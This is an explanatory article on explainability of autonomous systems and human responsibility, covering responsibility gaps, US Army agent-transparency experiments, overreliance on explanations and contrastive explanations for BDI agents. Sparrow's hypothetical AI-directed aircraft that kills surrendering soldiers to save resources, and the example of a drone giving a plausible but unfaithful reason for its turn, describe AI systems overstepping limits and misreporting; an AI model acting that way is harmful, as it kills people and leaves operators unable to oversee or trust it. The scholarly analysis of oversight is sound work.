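# Explainability of autonomous systems and human responsibility

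## What explanations and responsibility mean for autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses some of its own actions after a person has set it a task. Drones, self-driving cars, targeting software and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) all do this to some degree. The explainability of such a system is the extent to which people can find out why it did something or what it will do next. Engineers want explainability so they can find faults. Courts, armies and the public want it because people have to answer for what these systems do, and it is hard for them to answer for actions they don't understand.

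Imagine a police force that sends a drone along a fixed route to film a street festival. The drone's software is allowed to steer it off the route to avoid obstacles. Halfway along, the drone leaves the route, loses height over a side street and hits a woman on her doorstep.

Before take-off, the commander, who approved the flight and set its limits, needed to know in what conditions the drone would leave its route, how often, and how close to people it would then fly. The operator, who was watching from a ground station, had perhaps ten seconds to work out whether the turn was a detour or a fault, what would come next, and whether to take over. The investigator arrives afterwards and wants to know the order of events, what caused the turn, and what each person knew or could have known at each moment.

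McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, sort explanations along similar lines. A global explanation covers a whole model, and a local one covers a single output. Either can come before, with or after the output. In their scheme, a regulator who approves a system needs global explanations before deployment. An expert user, such as a remote pilot, also needs local ones at the moment of decision, and an accident investigator needs both kinds after the event. Their list does not include commanders, whose job before take-off most resembles the regulator's.

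### Senses of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean several things. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) complain that people debating AI rarely specify which kind of responsibility they mean. They start from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility.

Causal responsibility is how far an agent's conduct contributed to an outcome. The drone has some causal responsibility, and so does the operator if she reacted slowly, but that alone doesn't make either of them blameworthy. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job, such as the operator's duty to watch her screen and the commander's duty to set sensible limits. These duties exist before anything goes wrong. An agent is morally responsible if it is an appropriate subject of praise or blame.

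Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who has a right to demand an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide it into moral and public accountability. A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis falls short in moral accountability. A public agency that cannot explain its decisions to citizens falls short in public accountability, the kind the police force owes the town. Liability is the legal duty to bear punishment or pay for harm. In *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from accountability because accountability requires justifications, while liability concerns legal or financial obligations.

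In practice, these can occur separately. An insurer can pay the woman's hospital bill even if nobody did wrong, and an operator can account for every second of the flight and still deserve blame. A log showing that the software, not the operator, commanded the turn helps settle the causal question, but not whether the operator was doing her job at the time or whether the commander should have approved the flight.

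### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, knowledge and control. In Matthias's version (*The responsibility gap*, 2004), the agent must know the particular facts surrounding the action, and must be able to form a decision freely and choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts.

Suppose the operator's screen shows, two seconds into the turn, that the drone has lost its position signal and is steering by camera alone, and that she has a working button that makes it hover. She then has both knowledge and control. Without the screen, she could still stop the drone, but she would have no explanation of what it was doing and so no reason to think she should stop it. If she has both the screen and the button but the radio link delays her command by fifteen seconds, she understands what is going wrong but can't stop the drone in time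 to prevent the accident. A better explanation would not help her, though it might have helped the commander who accepted a drone with that delay.

An explanation can give a person knowledge, but it increases their control only if it arrives early enough for them to act and they have some means of doing so.

After the harm, the same information can help the investigator establish what the operator knew and what she could have found out, though it cannot give her knowledge she lacked at the time. Ignorance excuses people only when they could not reasonably have avoided it, so the information may count against her. Once the warning about the position signal was on her screen, she can hardly plead that she did not know, even if it was one of forty items there.

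These techniques cannot provide everything people need to know. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods describe how a system arrived at an output but do not offer good reasons for it. The drone may have turned because its software misclassified a shadow as a wall. Whether anyone should have flown that software over people's homes is a question for those who trained, tested and bought it.

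### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility, although it seems that someone ought to. Matthias introduced the term for machines that learn. He begins with ordinary devices, where the operating manual settles most cases. The maker specifies what the device will do, and the operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If a man burns down his house with a candle, the fault is his, but if the candle explodes, the fault is the manufacturer's. Matthias then argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

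1. People are justly responsible only for what they can know about and control.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so its behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as on its original program.
3. The programmer cannot read those rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numerical weights, and people can only infer its contents by testing it. Where a machine learns by trial and error, mistakes are part of the method and not a defect that a better programmer would have removed.
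4. The operator often cannot supervise the machine either, because it has better information than she does, or acts too fast.
5. For a growing class of actions, then, nobody has enough control to bear responsibility, and to blame someone anyway would be unjust.
6. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. It has to deal with the gap in its morals and its laws.

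In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular failure.

Perhaps the weakest point is how much knowledge the first step demands. People often deserve blame for running a risk whose exact outcome they could not foresee. A police commander who knows that one flight in five hundred strays from its route has information relevant to deciding whether to fly over a festival. Matthias rejects the reply that makers can predict such machines statistically, because a statistic is no guarantee against error. Yet he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warning of their dangers. The second step also requires learning during use, so a drone whose maker fixed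 its software before delivery falls outside that step, though its network may be just as hard to read.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war and adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He bases this premise on the idea that respect for an enemy requires at least that someone answer for killing him. Sparrow then imagines an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for instance because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He asks whom a court should try for the killings.

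Sparrow thinks the programmers of an autonomous weapon are at fault only if they were negligent. If they declared its limitations, the buyer accepted the risk. Their connection to its acts also weakens as it decides more for itself, much as parents become less responsible for what their children do once they have grown up. An officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. He thinks the rule fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine what it does. Holding the machine itself responsible would require being able to punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer in ways that move us, which he doubts machines will ever have. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the victims, because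 nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or to the officer, because he is blamed for something he did not control. His nearest comparison is with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be held responsible.

He does not think that requiring human approval will solve the problem for long. Combat keeps getting faster and enemies can jam radio links, so armies will feel pressure to remove the human from the decision. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to sort the objects on his display into friend and foe.

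An explanation would help with Matthias's third step, the unreadable rules, and with the pilot's dependence on a display he cannot check. It would hardly help with the central case, Sparrow's aircraft. Even if the aircraft stated its reasons for the bombing with perfect accuracy, the question of whom to try would remain just as open.

Critics have answered Sparrow's argument in several ways. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible for everything done in a conflict, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what the robots do. This answers the objection that holding the officer responsible is unfair, because the officer has volunteered. It is less clear that volunteering makes the officer blameworthy, as opposed to accountable or liable. Consent is also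 weak when the officer cannot describe the risk, so the proposal depends on good explanations before use. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that Sparrow looked for a single culprit when the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. *Responsibility gaps and technology* is more sceptical, and attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", whose names roughly match the two conditions of knowledge and control.

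Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer the most important reply for explainability, because they deny that opacity or learning is the whole cause of responsibility gaps. Large organisations produced harms without culprits long before machine learning, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Behind one automated car they count a driver, a carmaker, two software companies, other drivers whose experience feeds the system, and separate agencies for standards, traffic and licences. Each might contribute a little to a crash and have a fair excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A gap in active responsibility means that designers and users may lack the awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Masood and Ahmed, 2025) likewise lists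 the black-box problem alongside unpredictable outcomes, the complexity of settings with many agents, and the changing role of human oversight.

Explanations help with some of these four gaps much more than others. They help most with moral accountability, since a doctor who understands a diagnosis can pass on the reasons for it. Public accountability also needs an agency that is willing to disclose the reasons, which is less likely when it has bought its software from a private company. An explanation can at best prompt active responsibility, because an engineer who looks only at technical performance may ignore it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that promoters of explainable AI risk "technical solutionism", the belief that better techniques alone will settle a moral and social problem. They propose designing whole organisations, not just machines, for meaningful human control.

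### Kinds of explanation

Researchers have built many kinds of explanations for autonomous systems. These explanations differ mainly in the question they answer, and therefore in who can use them and when.

| Family | Question it answers | Example from the drone case | Main user and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays of plans and reasons | What is the system doing, why, and what does it expect to happen? | "Position signal lost; steering by camera; returning to route in 20 seconds" | Operator, during the flight |
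| Goal-based and contrastive answers | What was the action for, and why this rather than that? | It descended rather than climbed because a climb would have broken its height limit | Operator during the flight; investigator afterwards |
| Summaries of learned policies | How does the system usually act in situations of this kind? | With a weak signal and an obstacle ahead, it usually turns and loses height | Commander, before take-off |
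| Simulated alternatives | What would have happened if something had been different? | Without the low sun in its camera, the simulated drone stays on its route | Investigator, after the harm; designer, before use |
| Event records | What happened, in what order, and who or what commanded it? | The software commanded the turn; the operator pressed "hover" six seconds later | Investigator, after the harm |
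| Data provenance | Where did the data come from, how old are they, and who approved them? | The drone's map was two years old and lacked a new building | Commander before take-off; investigator afterwards |
| Reasoning traces | What did a language model write while it was choosing an action? | The planning model wrote that a short cut would save battery power | Operator during the flight; investigator afterwards |

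Several explanations of an autonomous system's action can be correct at once. For example, a drone may have lost its signal, done what it usually does in such cases and relied on an old map. An investigator will probably want all of this information, but an operator with only ten seconds could not have read half of it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Some models are simple enough for a person to read. A short decision tree, for example, is a chain of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow to see how the model reaches its decision. Engineers call such models interpretable by design. For a large neural network, they usually turn to post hoc explanation, which leaves the network unchanged and constructs a separate account of its outputs. McDermid and colleagues describe a popular method, LIME, which alters a single input in many small ways, records how the output changes, and fits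 a simple model to the results. The simple model serves as the explanation, on the assumption that it behaves like the network for inputs close to the original.

Post hoc methods can still reveal things that performance figures don't show. McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks of different design on records of 1,839 intensive-care admissions, to predict when a patient was ready to come off a ventilator. On 231 further admissions, the first network was right 86.5% of the time and the second 87.1%, a difference that gave a regulator almost no basis for choosing between them. They then applied DeepLIFT, a method that scores how much each input contributed to an output. Age, gender and ethnicity scored close to zero in the first network, but age and gender scored noticeably higher in the second. McDermid and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove the absence of bias,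 but a regulator can use the scores to decide what to ask. DeepLIFT took one or two minutes on a modest computer, which is fast enough for a regulator but far too slow for the drone's operator.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the behaviour, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can have much of one quality and little of the other. Suppose a drone reports that it turned to avoid a crane, and the video does show a crane, but the real cause was a false position reading. The operator is satisfied, the commander moves the next route away from cranes, and the next drone makes the same turn. An engineer could expose the error by rerunning the flight in a simulator without the crane and finding that the drone still turns.

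Unfaithful explanations matter for responsibility because responsibility requires knowledge, and these explanations give only the appearance of it. The operator believes that she understands the drone, and an outside observer would think so too. Giving no explanation is not a safe alternative. Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues (2019) note in *Explainable Agents and Robots* that when a robot gives no explanation, its users make one up, and that explanation may not match how the robot works either.

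Some researchers say people should insist on interpretable models wherever lives are at stake. McDermid and colleagues instead weigh the gain in understanding against a possible loss of performance. They think a more powerful model may be justifiable in a self-driving car if it still allows investigators to analyse accidents. They doubt that drivers would get much use from explanations on the road. This view of drivers is reasonable, but it means accepting that the person in the car could not know enough to take the blame.

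### What surveys of the field have found

Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed research from 2008 to 2018 on robots and software agents that explain their own behaviour. They collected 303 papers and kept 62. Of these, 59% included a user study, although many of the studies used fairly simple scenarios. Another 9% tested only the algorithm, and 32% had no evaluation. The reviewers also graded how well each paper presented its results, and gave 27 of the 62 their lowest mark.

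Other counts in the review are less encouraging for using explanations to assign responsibility. Only 16% of the papers adapted explanations to the person receiving them, so most made no allowance for the differing needs of an operator and an investigator. In 39 papers, the explanations had no basis in psychology or social science. Ten papers offered detailed explanations of a decision's underlying cause, which an investigator would want. Four offered post hoc explanations, which need not follow the system's actual reasoning. The user studies mainly tested whether people found explanations useful and natural, which measures plausibility but does not show whether the explanations are true.

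How much has improved since then is unclear. Kong and colleagues compared 30 earlier surveys, 22 of them from 2022 or later, so the field has grown. Three of the surveys dealt with systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error), and one from 2023 was entirely about evaluating explanations. But they found that researchers used the basic terms inconsistently, and that surveys often reported a lack of structured frameworks for explanation in human-machine teams. They recorded which topics each survey covered, but not how many of the underlying studies involved users, so their comparison cannot show whether the 59% has risen.

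## US Army displays for an operator directing several uncrewed vehicles

From 2013, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory studied what an operator needs to see when software plans for several vehicles at once. Much of this work was part of IMPACT, a project of three US armed services. In its scenario, one person defends a coastal base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. A software agent chooses the vehicles and plans their routes. The operator can adjust the agent's plan or choose another. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) stress in *Humans and Autonomy* that the operator has the final say.

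Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, write that under military doctrine human operators are responsible for the results of such systems, meaning that they understand the risks and limitations. They argue that a planning agent must therefore be transparent to the supervisor responsible for the consequences. On this view, the display is a large part of what entitles the Army to hold her responsible, so it is important whether the display helps her find a bad plan or only makes her more comfortable approving it.

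### The three levels of the SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model as a guide to what such a display should contain. The model takes its structure from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person keeps track of changing surroundings by perceiving the things around her, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the example of a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, infers their probable aim from their grouping and position, and judges how likely they are to attack.

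The SAT model applies the same three steps to the agent:

- Level 1 shows the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 shows its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 shows what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are.

Endsley's levels build on one another, since a pilot cannot project the movements of aircraft she hasn't noticed. Chen and colleagues do not require a display to cover all three levels, and suggest that the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough when time is short. An operator who relies on these alone may decide well, but she will have little to tell an investigator who asks why the plan seemed sound.

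One screen that Bhaskara describes comes from an IMPACT experiment and shows a search for a man. The agent's Plan A uses an aircraft called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther. At level 1, the operator sees the plan and the vehicles on a map. Level 2 adds the weight that the agent gives to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, with a few lines of text stating that Hawk is the fastest aircraft, that Panther can avoid pedestrians, and that both search well in poor visibility. Level 3 adds the predicted success of each plan on the same four measures, and a sentence explaining that Hawk should arrive first and that Panther will move quickly on the base road. A last line gives the uncertainty, which is that the length of the search is unknown and the agent has assumed it will be short.

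If a patrol radios that a broken-down lorry is blocking the base road, an operator who sees only the bare plan has no reason to connect the message to the plan. If the screen also shows that Panther's speed depends on that road, she can see that the plan rests on an assumption she knows is false. The line about uncertainty helps in the same way. If she has heard that the man is hiding, she can doubt the assumption that the search will be short and prefer vehicles with more fuel.

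### Trust calibration

Chen and colleagues wanted operators to have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the agent's actual reliability. A good display should reveal when the agent is poor and lower operators' trust in it, so the researchers did not expect transparency to increase trust. They judged displays by what operators did with the agent's advice.

| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator overrides the advice |
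|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance | Disuse, from too little trust |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse or overreliance, from too much trust | Correct rejection |

A transparent display should produce many correct acceptances and correct rejections. Chen and colleagues also list a fifth outcome, in which the operator rightly rejects bad advice but replaces it with another wrong plan.

### Choosing between two plans

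*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model with a simplified version of IMPACT. College students played the operator, and for every mission the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as second best. Each student completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only the plan. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic. The highest added projections and their uncertainty, such as a warning that the effect of fog on speed was unknown.

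Plan A was wrong in three of the eight missions because the agent had not taken into account outside information, such as the commander's intentions or new intelligence. Before each mission, the students received four messages, two of them relevant, so they had a chance to notice what the agent had missed.

Students correctly accepted Plan A in 87% of cases when they saw the agent's reasons and in 89% when they also saw its uncertainty, a negligible difference. Bhaskara reports that adding reasons raised the rate by 11 percentage points, which implies about 76% when students saw only the plan. Correct rejections also increased, since Barnes and colleagues report that both misuse and disuse fell at the two fuller levels of transparency. Neither response time nor workload rose with transparency. Mercado and colleagues reported that trust did, though according to Bhaskara it rose only when students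 saw the agent's uncertainty.

These results are encouraging, but the figures for rejection rest on little data. Each student saw only three bad recommendations per level, so one mistake removed a third of the possible score. The design also made overriding easy, because Plan B was always right when Plan A was wrong. Students therefore could not produce Chen and colleagues' fifth outcome by rejecting a bad plan and inventing another bad one. An operator at a real base could make that mistake, because she can change vehicles and routes freely.

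Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a revised screen and separated uncertainty from the other projections. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army's SAT experiments, reports that students again performed best with the fullest display and that their workload did not rise. But this time they took longer to respond, presumably because they were reading more. Barnes and colleagues add that the improvement from showing uncertainty was clearest in correct rejections. Bhaskara noted that an early account of the results omitted the statistics for correct acceptances.

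The students rated the display less usable when it included uncertainty, even though that version helped them most. According to Barnes and colleagues, the students' trust did not rise significantly either. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two SAT experiments, likewise reports that trust stopped rising once the interface included uncertainty. A designer who chose displays by their trust or usability scores might have removed the information that helped students reject bad plans.

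### The Autonomous Squad Member

The same laboratory applied the SAT model to the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. The robot chooses whether to move on, go around an obstacle or take cover, and weighs competing aims such as saving time and saving resources. A soldier who is watching for the enemy can only glance at the robot's screen.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups. One group saw the robot's current status. The second also saw which parts of the terrain would help or hinder the robot, to show its reasoning. The third saw all of this plus projections and uncertainty. The students then answered questions about what the robot was doing. Boyce and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in understanding or workload. Trust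 increased over the session only in the group that saw status and reasons. They concluded that such displays could improve both trust and situation awareness. Their results do not support the claim about awareness, although an experiment with so few people in each group could easily have missed a modest effect.

In a later experiment, Selkowitz and colleagues had each participant use four versions of the display while watching a virtual landscape for threats. When the display showed projections as well as the robot's status and reasons, participants better understood why the robot was acting as it did and better predicted what it would do next. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Trust was highest with projections, and workload was much the same across the four versions.

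Showing uncertainty helped in IMPACT but not with the robot. One likely reason is that the IMPACT operator had a decision to make and could use a line about a doubtful assumption to see what to check first. The people watching the robot had nothing to approve, so the robot experiments can show whether a display informs people, but not whether it stops them from accepting a bad decision.

### The cost of transparency

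Chen and colleagues had expected more information to mean more work for the operator, but Mercado and colleagues claimed that their results showed better performance without added workload or delay. Later research mostly supports the claim about workload. Bhaskara reviewed five experiments and found that reasons generally improved performance without any clear effect on workload. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation by van de Merwe about autonomous collision avoidance, reports effects on situation awareness and performance but none on mental workload. In one of the exceptions, Helldin and colleagues showed operators how accurate and certain an automated target classifier was, and the operators classified targets better but took longer and reported more work.

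The effect on time is less settled, since the students in the IMPACT follow-up also slowed down. Unchanged workload is also hard to interpret. It may mean that people absorbed the extra information easily, or that they hardly looked at it.

Adding information can also cancel the benefit of an explanation. The Army's RoboLeader, another planning agent, advised participants who were guiding a convoy through a simulated town. One version only recommended a change of route. A second also gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third added that the report was an hour old. Participants who saw the reason without the report's age chose better routes and accepted fewer bad recommendations out of complacency. Those who also saw the age did about as badly as those who got no reason. The researchers suspected that participants found the age hard to interpret. Fog reported an hour earlier could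 have cleared or persisted.

A second RoboLeader experiment gave participants information about both routes, so they depended less on the agent. This time, the agent's reasons seemed to help no one much and appeared to harm people who had scored high on a complacency questionnaire. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* concludes that designers should adjust how much reasoning the agent shows to the operator and what she already knows.

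### Explanations and overreliance

In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not it was right. Their participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school entrance questions, which are very different tasks from directing drones, but later experiments with uncrewed vehicles have raised a similar concern.

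*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students each handled 200 missions. A program called the Recommender compared two vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover them, and allowed for conditions such as rain. It proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and on a quarter of the missions its choice was wrong. The students had 25 seconds to accept Plan A or take Plan B, and learned after each mission whether they had been right. For half of the missions, they saw little more than the weight the Recommender gave each measure. For the other half, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each measure, which conditions it had taken into account and how it had calculated the scores.

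The fuller display made the Recommender's mistakes visible. If its calculations left out the rain, for example, the map showed a rain symbol but the graph of those calculations did not. With this display, students accepted more of the good advice but did not reject more of the bad advice. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the Recommender more.

The researchers analysed these choices with two measures from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of good advice that people accept, *F* the share of bad advice that they accept, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell good advice from bad, is

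*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Bias is

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

and a negative value means a tendency to agree with the machine. The fuller display increased sensitivity and also strengthened the bias towards agreement.

Invented figures show how both can happen at once. Suppose a better display raises *H* from 80% to 90% while *F* stays at 40%. Sensitivity rises from 1.09 to 1.53, and *c* moves from −0.29 to −0.51. In 100 missions with 25 bad recommendations, correct decisions rise from 75 to about 82, but ten bad plans go ahead with either display. Accuracy improves only because people reject fewer good plans. If the bad plans are the ones that kill people, the better display prevents no deaths.

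About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. When the Recommender was less confident, these students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, and were no better at telling the two apart. The fuller display did not change this. An older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which an automated aid advised pilots on ice building up on their aircraft, had a similar result. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence accepted less bad advice, but many reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

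Two earlier uncrewed-vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues had also found that transparency made people more likely to agree with the automation. In another, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), people with more transparent displays rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at distinguishing it from good advice. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants in advance how reliable the automation would be. Transparency helped participants reject bad advice when they expected low reliability but not when they expected high reliability, possibly because people check an explanation properly only if they already suspect that something is wrong.

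This may partly explain why Mercado and colleagues got a better result. Their agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, often enough to keep students suspicious, while the Recommender was wrong in one out of four. The kinds of mistakes also differed. Mercado's students had read messages that the agent had not taken into account, so its reasons could show them what it had missed. The Recommender's mistakes were in its own calculations, and to find one, a student had to compare the graph with the map, and sometimes check the numbers, in under 25 seconds. In Bansal and colleagues' tasks, the person and the AI system worked from the same text, so an explanation probably served more as an argument for the answer than as a way to check it.

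The difference may also be partly chance. Each student in the 2024 experiment saw about 25 bad recommendations per display, compared with three per level in the earlier one, so the 2024 finding on rejections deserves more weight. But all of these participants were novices. Studies with experts in more realistic tasks, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally found that transparency improves performance, but performance can improve without operators correctly rejecting bad recommendations more often.

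### Correct rejection as evidence of responsibility

A trust score measures an operator's attitude to the agent, which can be a poor guide to her judgement. In the first RoboLeader experiment, participants who saw only a reason made the best decisions but reported less trust than the others. Accepting correct plans is also weak evidence of good judgement, because an operator who approves every plan without reading it will accept all the correct ones and make no errors until the agent does.

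To reject a bad plan correctly, the operator needs some reason to doubt it and a way to stop it, which comes close to the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires. But she could also reject bad plans by rejecting nearly every plan, so the rate of correct rejections is informative only if she still accepts most of the good ones. Even then, she may have rejected a bad plan on a hunch, so a better test would be to ask her what was wrong with it. If she can answer that the agent did not account for the rain, she can explain her decision to someone entitled to demand an explanation.

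These rates describe groups, so they cannot show what one operator understood on one mission. They are more useful for judging whoever chose her display. Suppose she approves a bad plan although she could have seen that the rain symbol was missing. An investigator who looks only at the screen may well conclude that she should have noticed. But if tests had already shown that people miss such errors just as often with that display as without it, her commander had reason to expect the mistake, and he and the display's suppliers bear some of the blame.

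## A search-and-rescue robot that answers "why this and not that?"

An uncrewed aircraft at a disaster site has accepted a request to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low and it flies off towards a charging station. The operator wants to know why it is going there instead of staying with the rescuer. A display like the US Army's would have to show her the aircraft's reasons before she asked, along with others she didn't need. An aircraft that answers questions can give her only the reasons she needs, provided she asks the right question.

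Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, used this scenario and five others to test how people respond to such answers.

### How a BDI agent chooses what to do

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores its goals and its information about the world in a form people can read. Its beliefs are statements it currently treats as true, such as "the battery is low". Its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted to reach them.

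Programmers write the plans in advance, often several for one goal, and attach a condition to each. When a goal comes up, the agent discards the plans whose conditions are false according to its beliefs, picks one of the rest and starts on its steps. A step can be a simple action or a smaller goal with plans of its own, so the whole program has the shape of a tree. Winikoff illustrates this with an agent that fetches coffee:

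- Get coffee, by one of these plans:
  - Kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available: get a card (its own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen, make the coffee.
  - Office coffee, if Ann is in her office: go there, take a pod, make the coffee.
  - Shop coffee, if the agent has money: go to the shop, pay, collect the coffee.

Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent gets its own card and makes coffee in the kitchen. Someone asks why it got its own card.

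The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain deliberate actions by what the person wanted, believed and valued. Winikoff's method searches the tree for the same kinds of reason:

1. It goes up the tree from the action and collects the goals on the way. It skips any goal that merely offered a choice of plans, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".
2. It collects the conditions that made the action possible, and the false conditions that ruled out other plans.
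3. Wherever the agent could have used another plan but didn't, it adds that the agent preferred the one it chose.

This produces a full answer with six parts. The agent's goal was to get coffee from the kitchen. It had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office. It preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The preferences are the weakest part, because the method infers them from the agent's choice. If an agent takes the first plan that fits, "I preferred it" only means that the agent chose that plan. Winikoff notes that programmers can also record how each plan affects the things the agent values, so the answer can include a reason for the preference.

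### Why people ask "why P rather than Q?"

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2019) reviewed research in philosophy and psychology and concluded that people seldom want to know all the causes of an event. They ask about things that surprise them because they expected something else, so "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?" Philosophers call what happened (P) the fact and what did not happen (Q) the foil. A contrastive explanation gives the difference between the two.

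The right answer depends on the foil. If Elizabeth opened a door because she was hot, that explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since the heat was an equally good reason to do that. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) takes up the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that an answer must name a cause of P that had no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. Miller adds two practical advantages. Whoever answers need not know every cause of P, and the foil shows which part of the system the person asking has not understood.

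Some philosophers think people also ask just "why this?", with no alternative in mind, when they are curious about how something came about. An accident investigator probably asks many such questions.

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) studied what people ask about machine-made plans. They showed 15 people plans in three settings and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. They classed about 90% of all the questions as contrastive. But in 75 cases, people asked why the plan included some action rather than leaving it out. Lipton argued that answering "why P rather than not-P?" requires giving all the causes of P, so for nearly half of these questions the contrast may not shorten the answer much.

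### Deriving the contrastive answer

Winikoff uses the foil to filter the explanation. Fact and foil are on different branches of the tree. The goals and conditions above the point where the branches divide apply to both, so they can't explain the difference. The method drops them and keeps the reasons for the choice made at that point.

| Reason in the full answer | Why its own card rather than a colleague's? | Why its own card rather than going to the shop? |
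|---|---|---|
| The goal was kitchen coffee | Dropped | Kept |
| It had its own card | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Dropped | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Dropped | Kept |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Dropped | Kept |

Winikoff gives the first of these contrastive answers, which has two reasons instead of six. Applying the same rules to the shop removes none of the six reasons, because the shop option branches off at the top of the tree. Ann's absence stays in the answer although it has nothing to do with the shop. If the person names no alternative, the method keeps every reason relevant to any possible alternative, which in this example is again all six.

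Contrastive answers shorten explanations more in larger trees. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil. Once full answers had more than ten parts, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed about the same, however long the full ones became.

### The pancake robot and the rescue aircraft

For the human study, Winikoff recruited adults online and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after removing people who failed attention checks or answered the trust questions inconsistently. Each participant read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about the rescue aircraft. In one pancake scenario, the robot mixed the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted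 to make pancakes and had no mixer, while the contrastive explanation mentioned only the missing mixer.

| Explanation | Median trust in the pancake robot (out of 5) | Median trust in the rescue aircraft (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |

Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones for both machines (*p* = 0.009 and 0.04). Trust with either kind of explanation did not differ significantly from trust with none. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who read no explanation.

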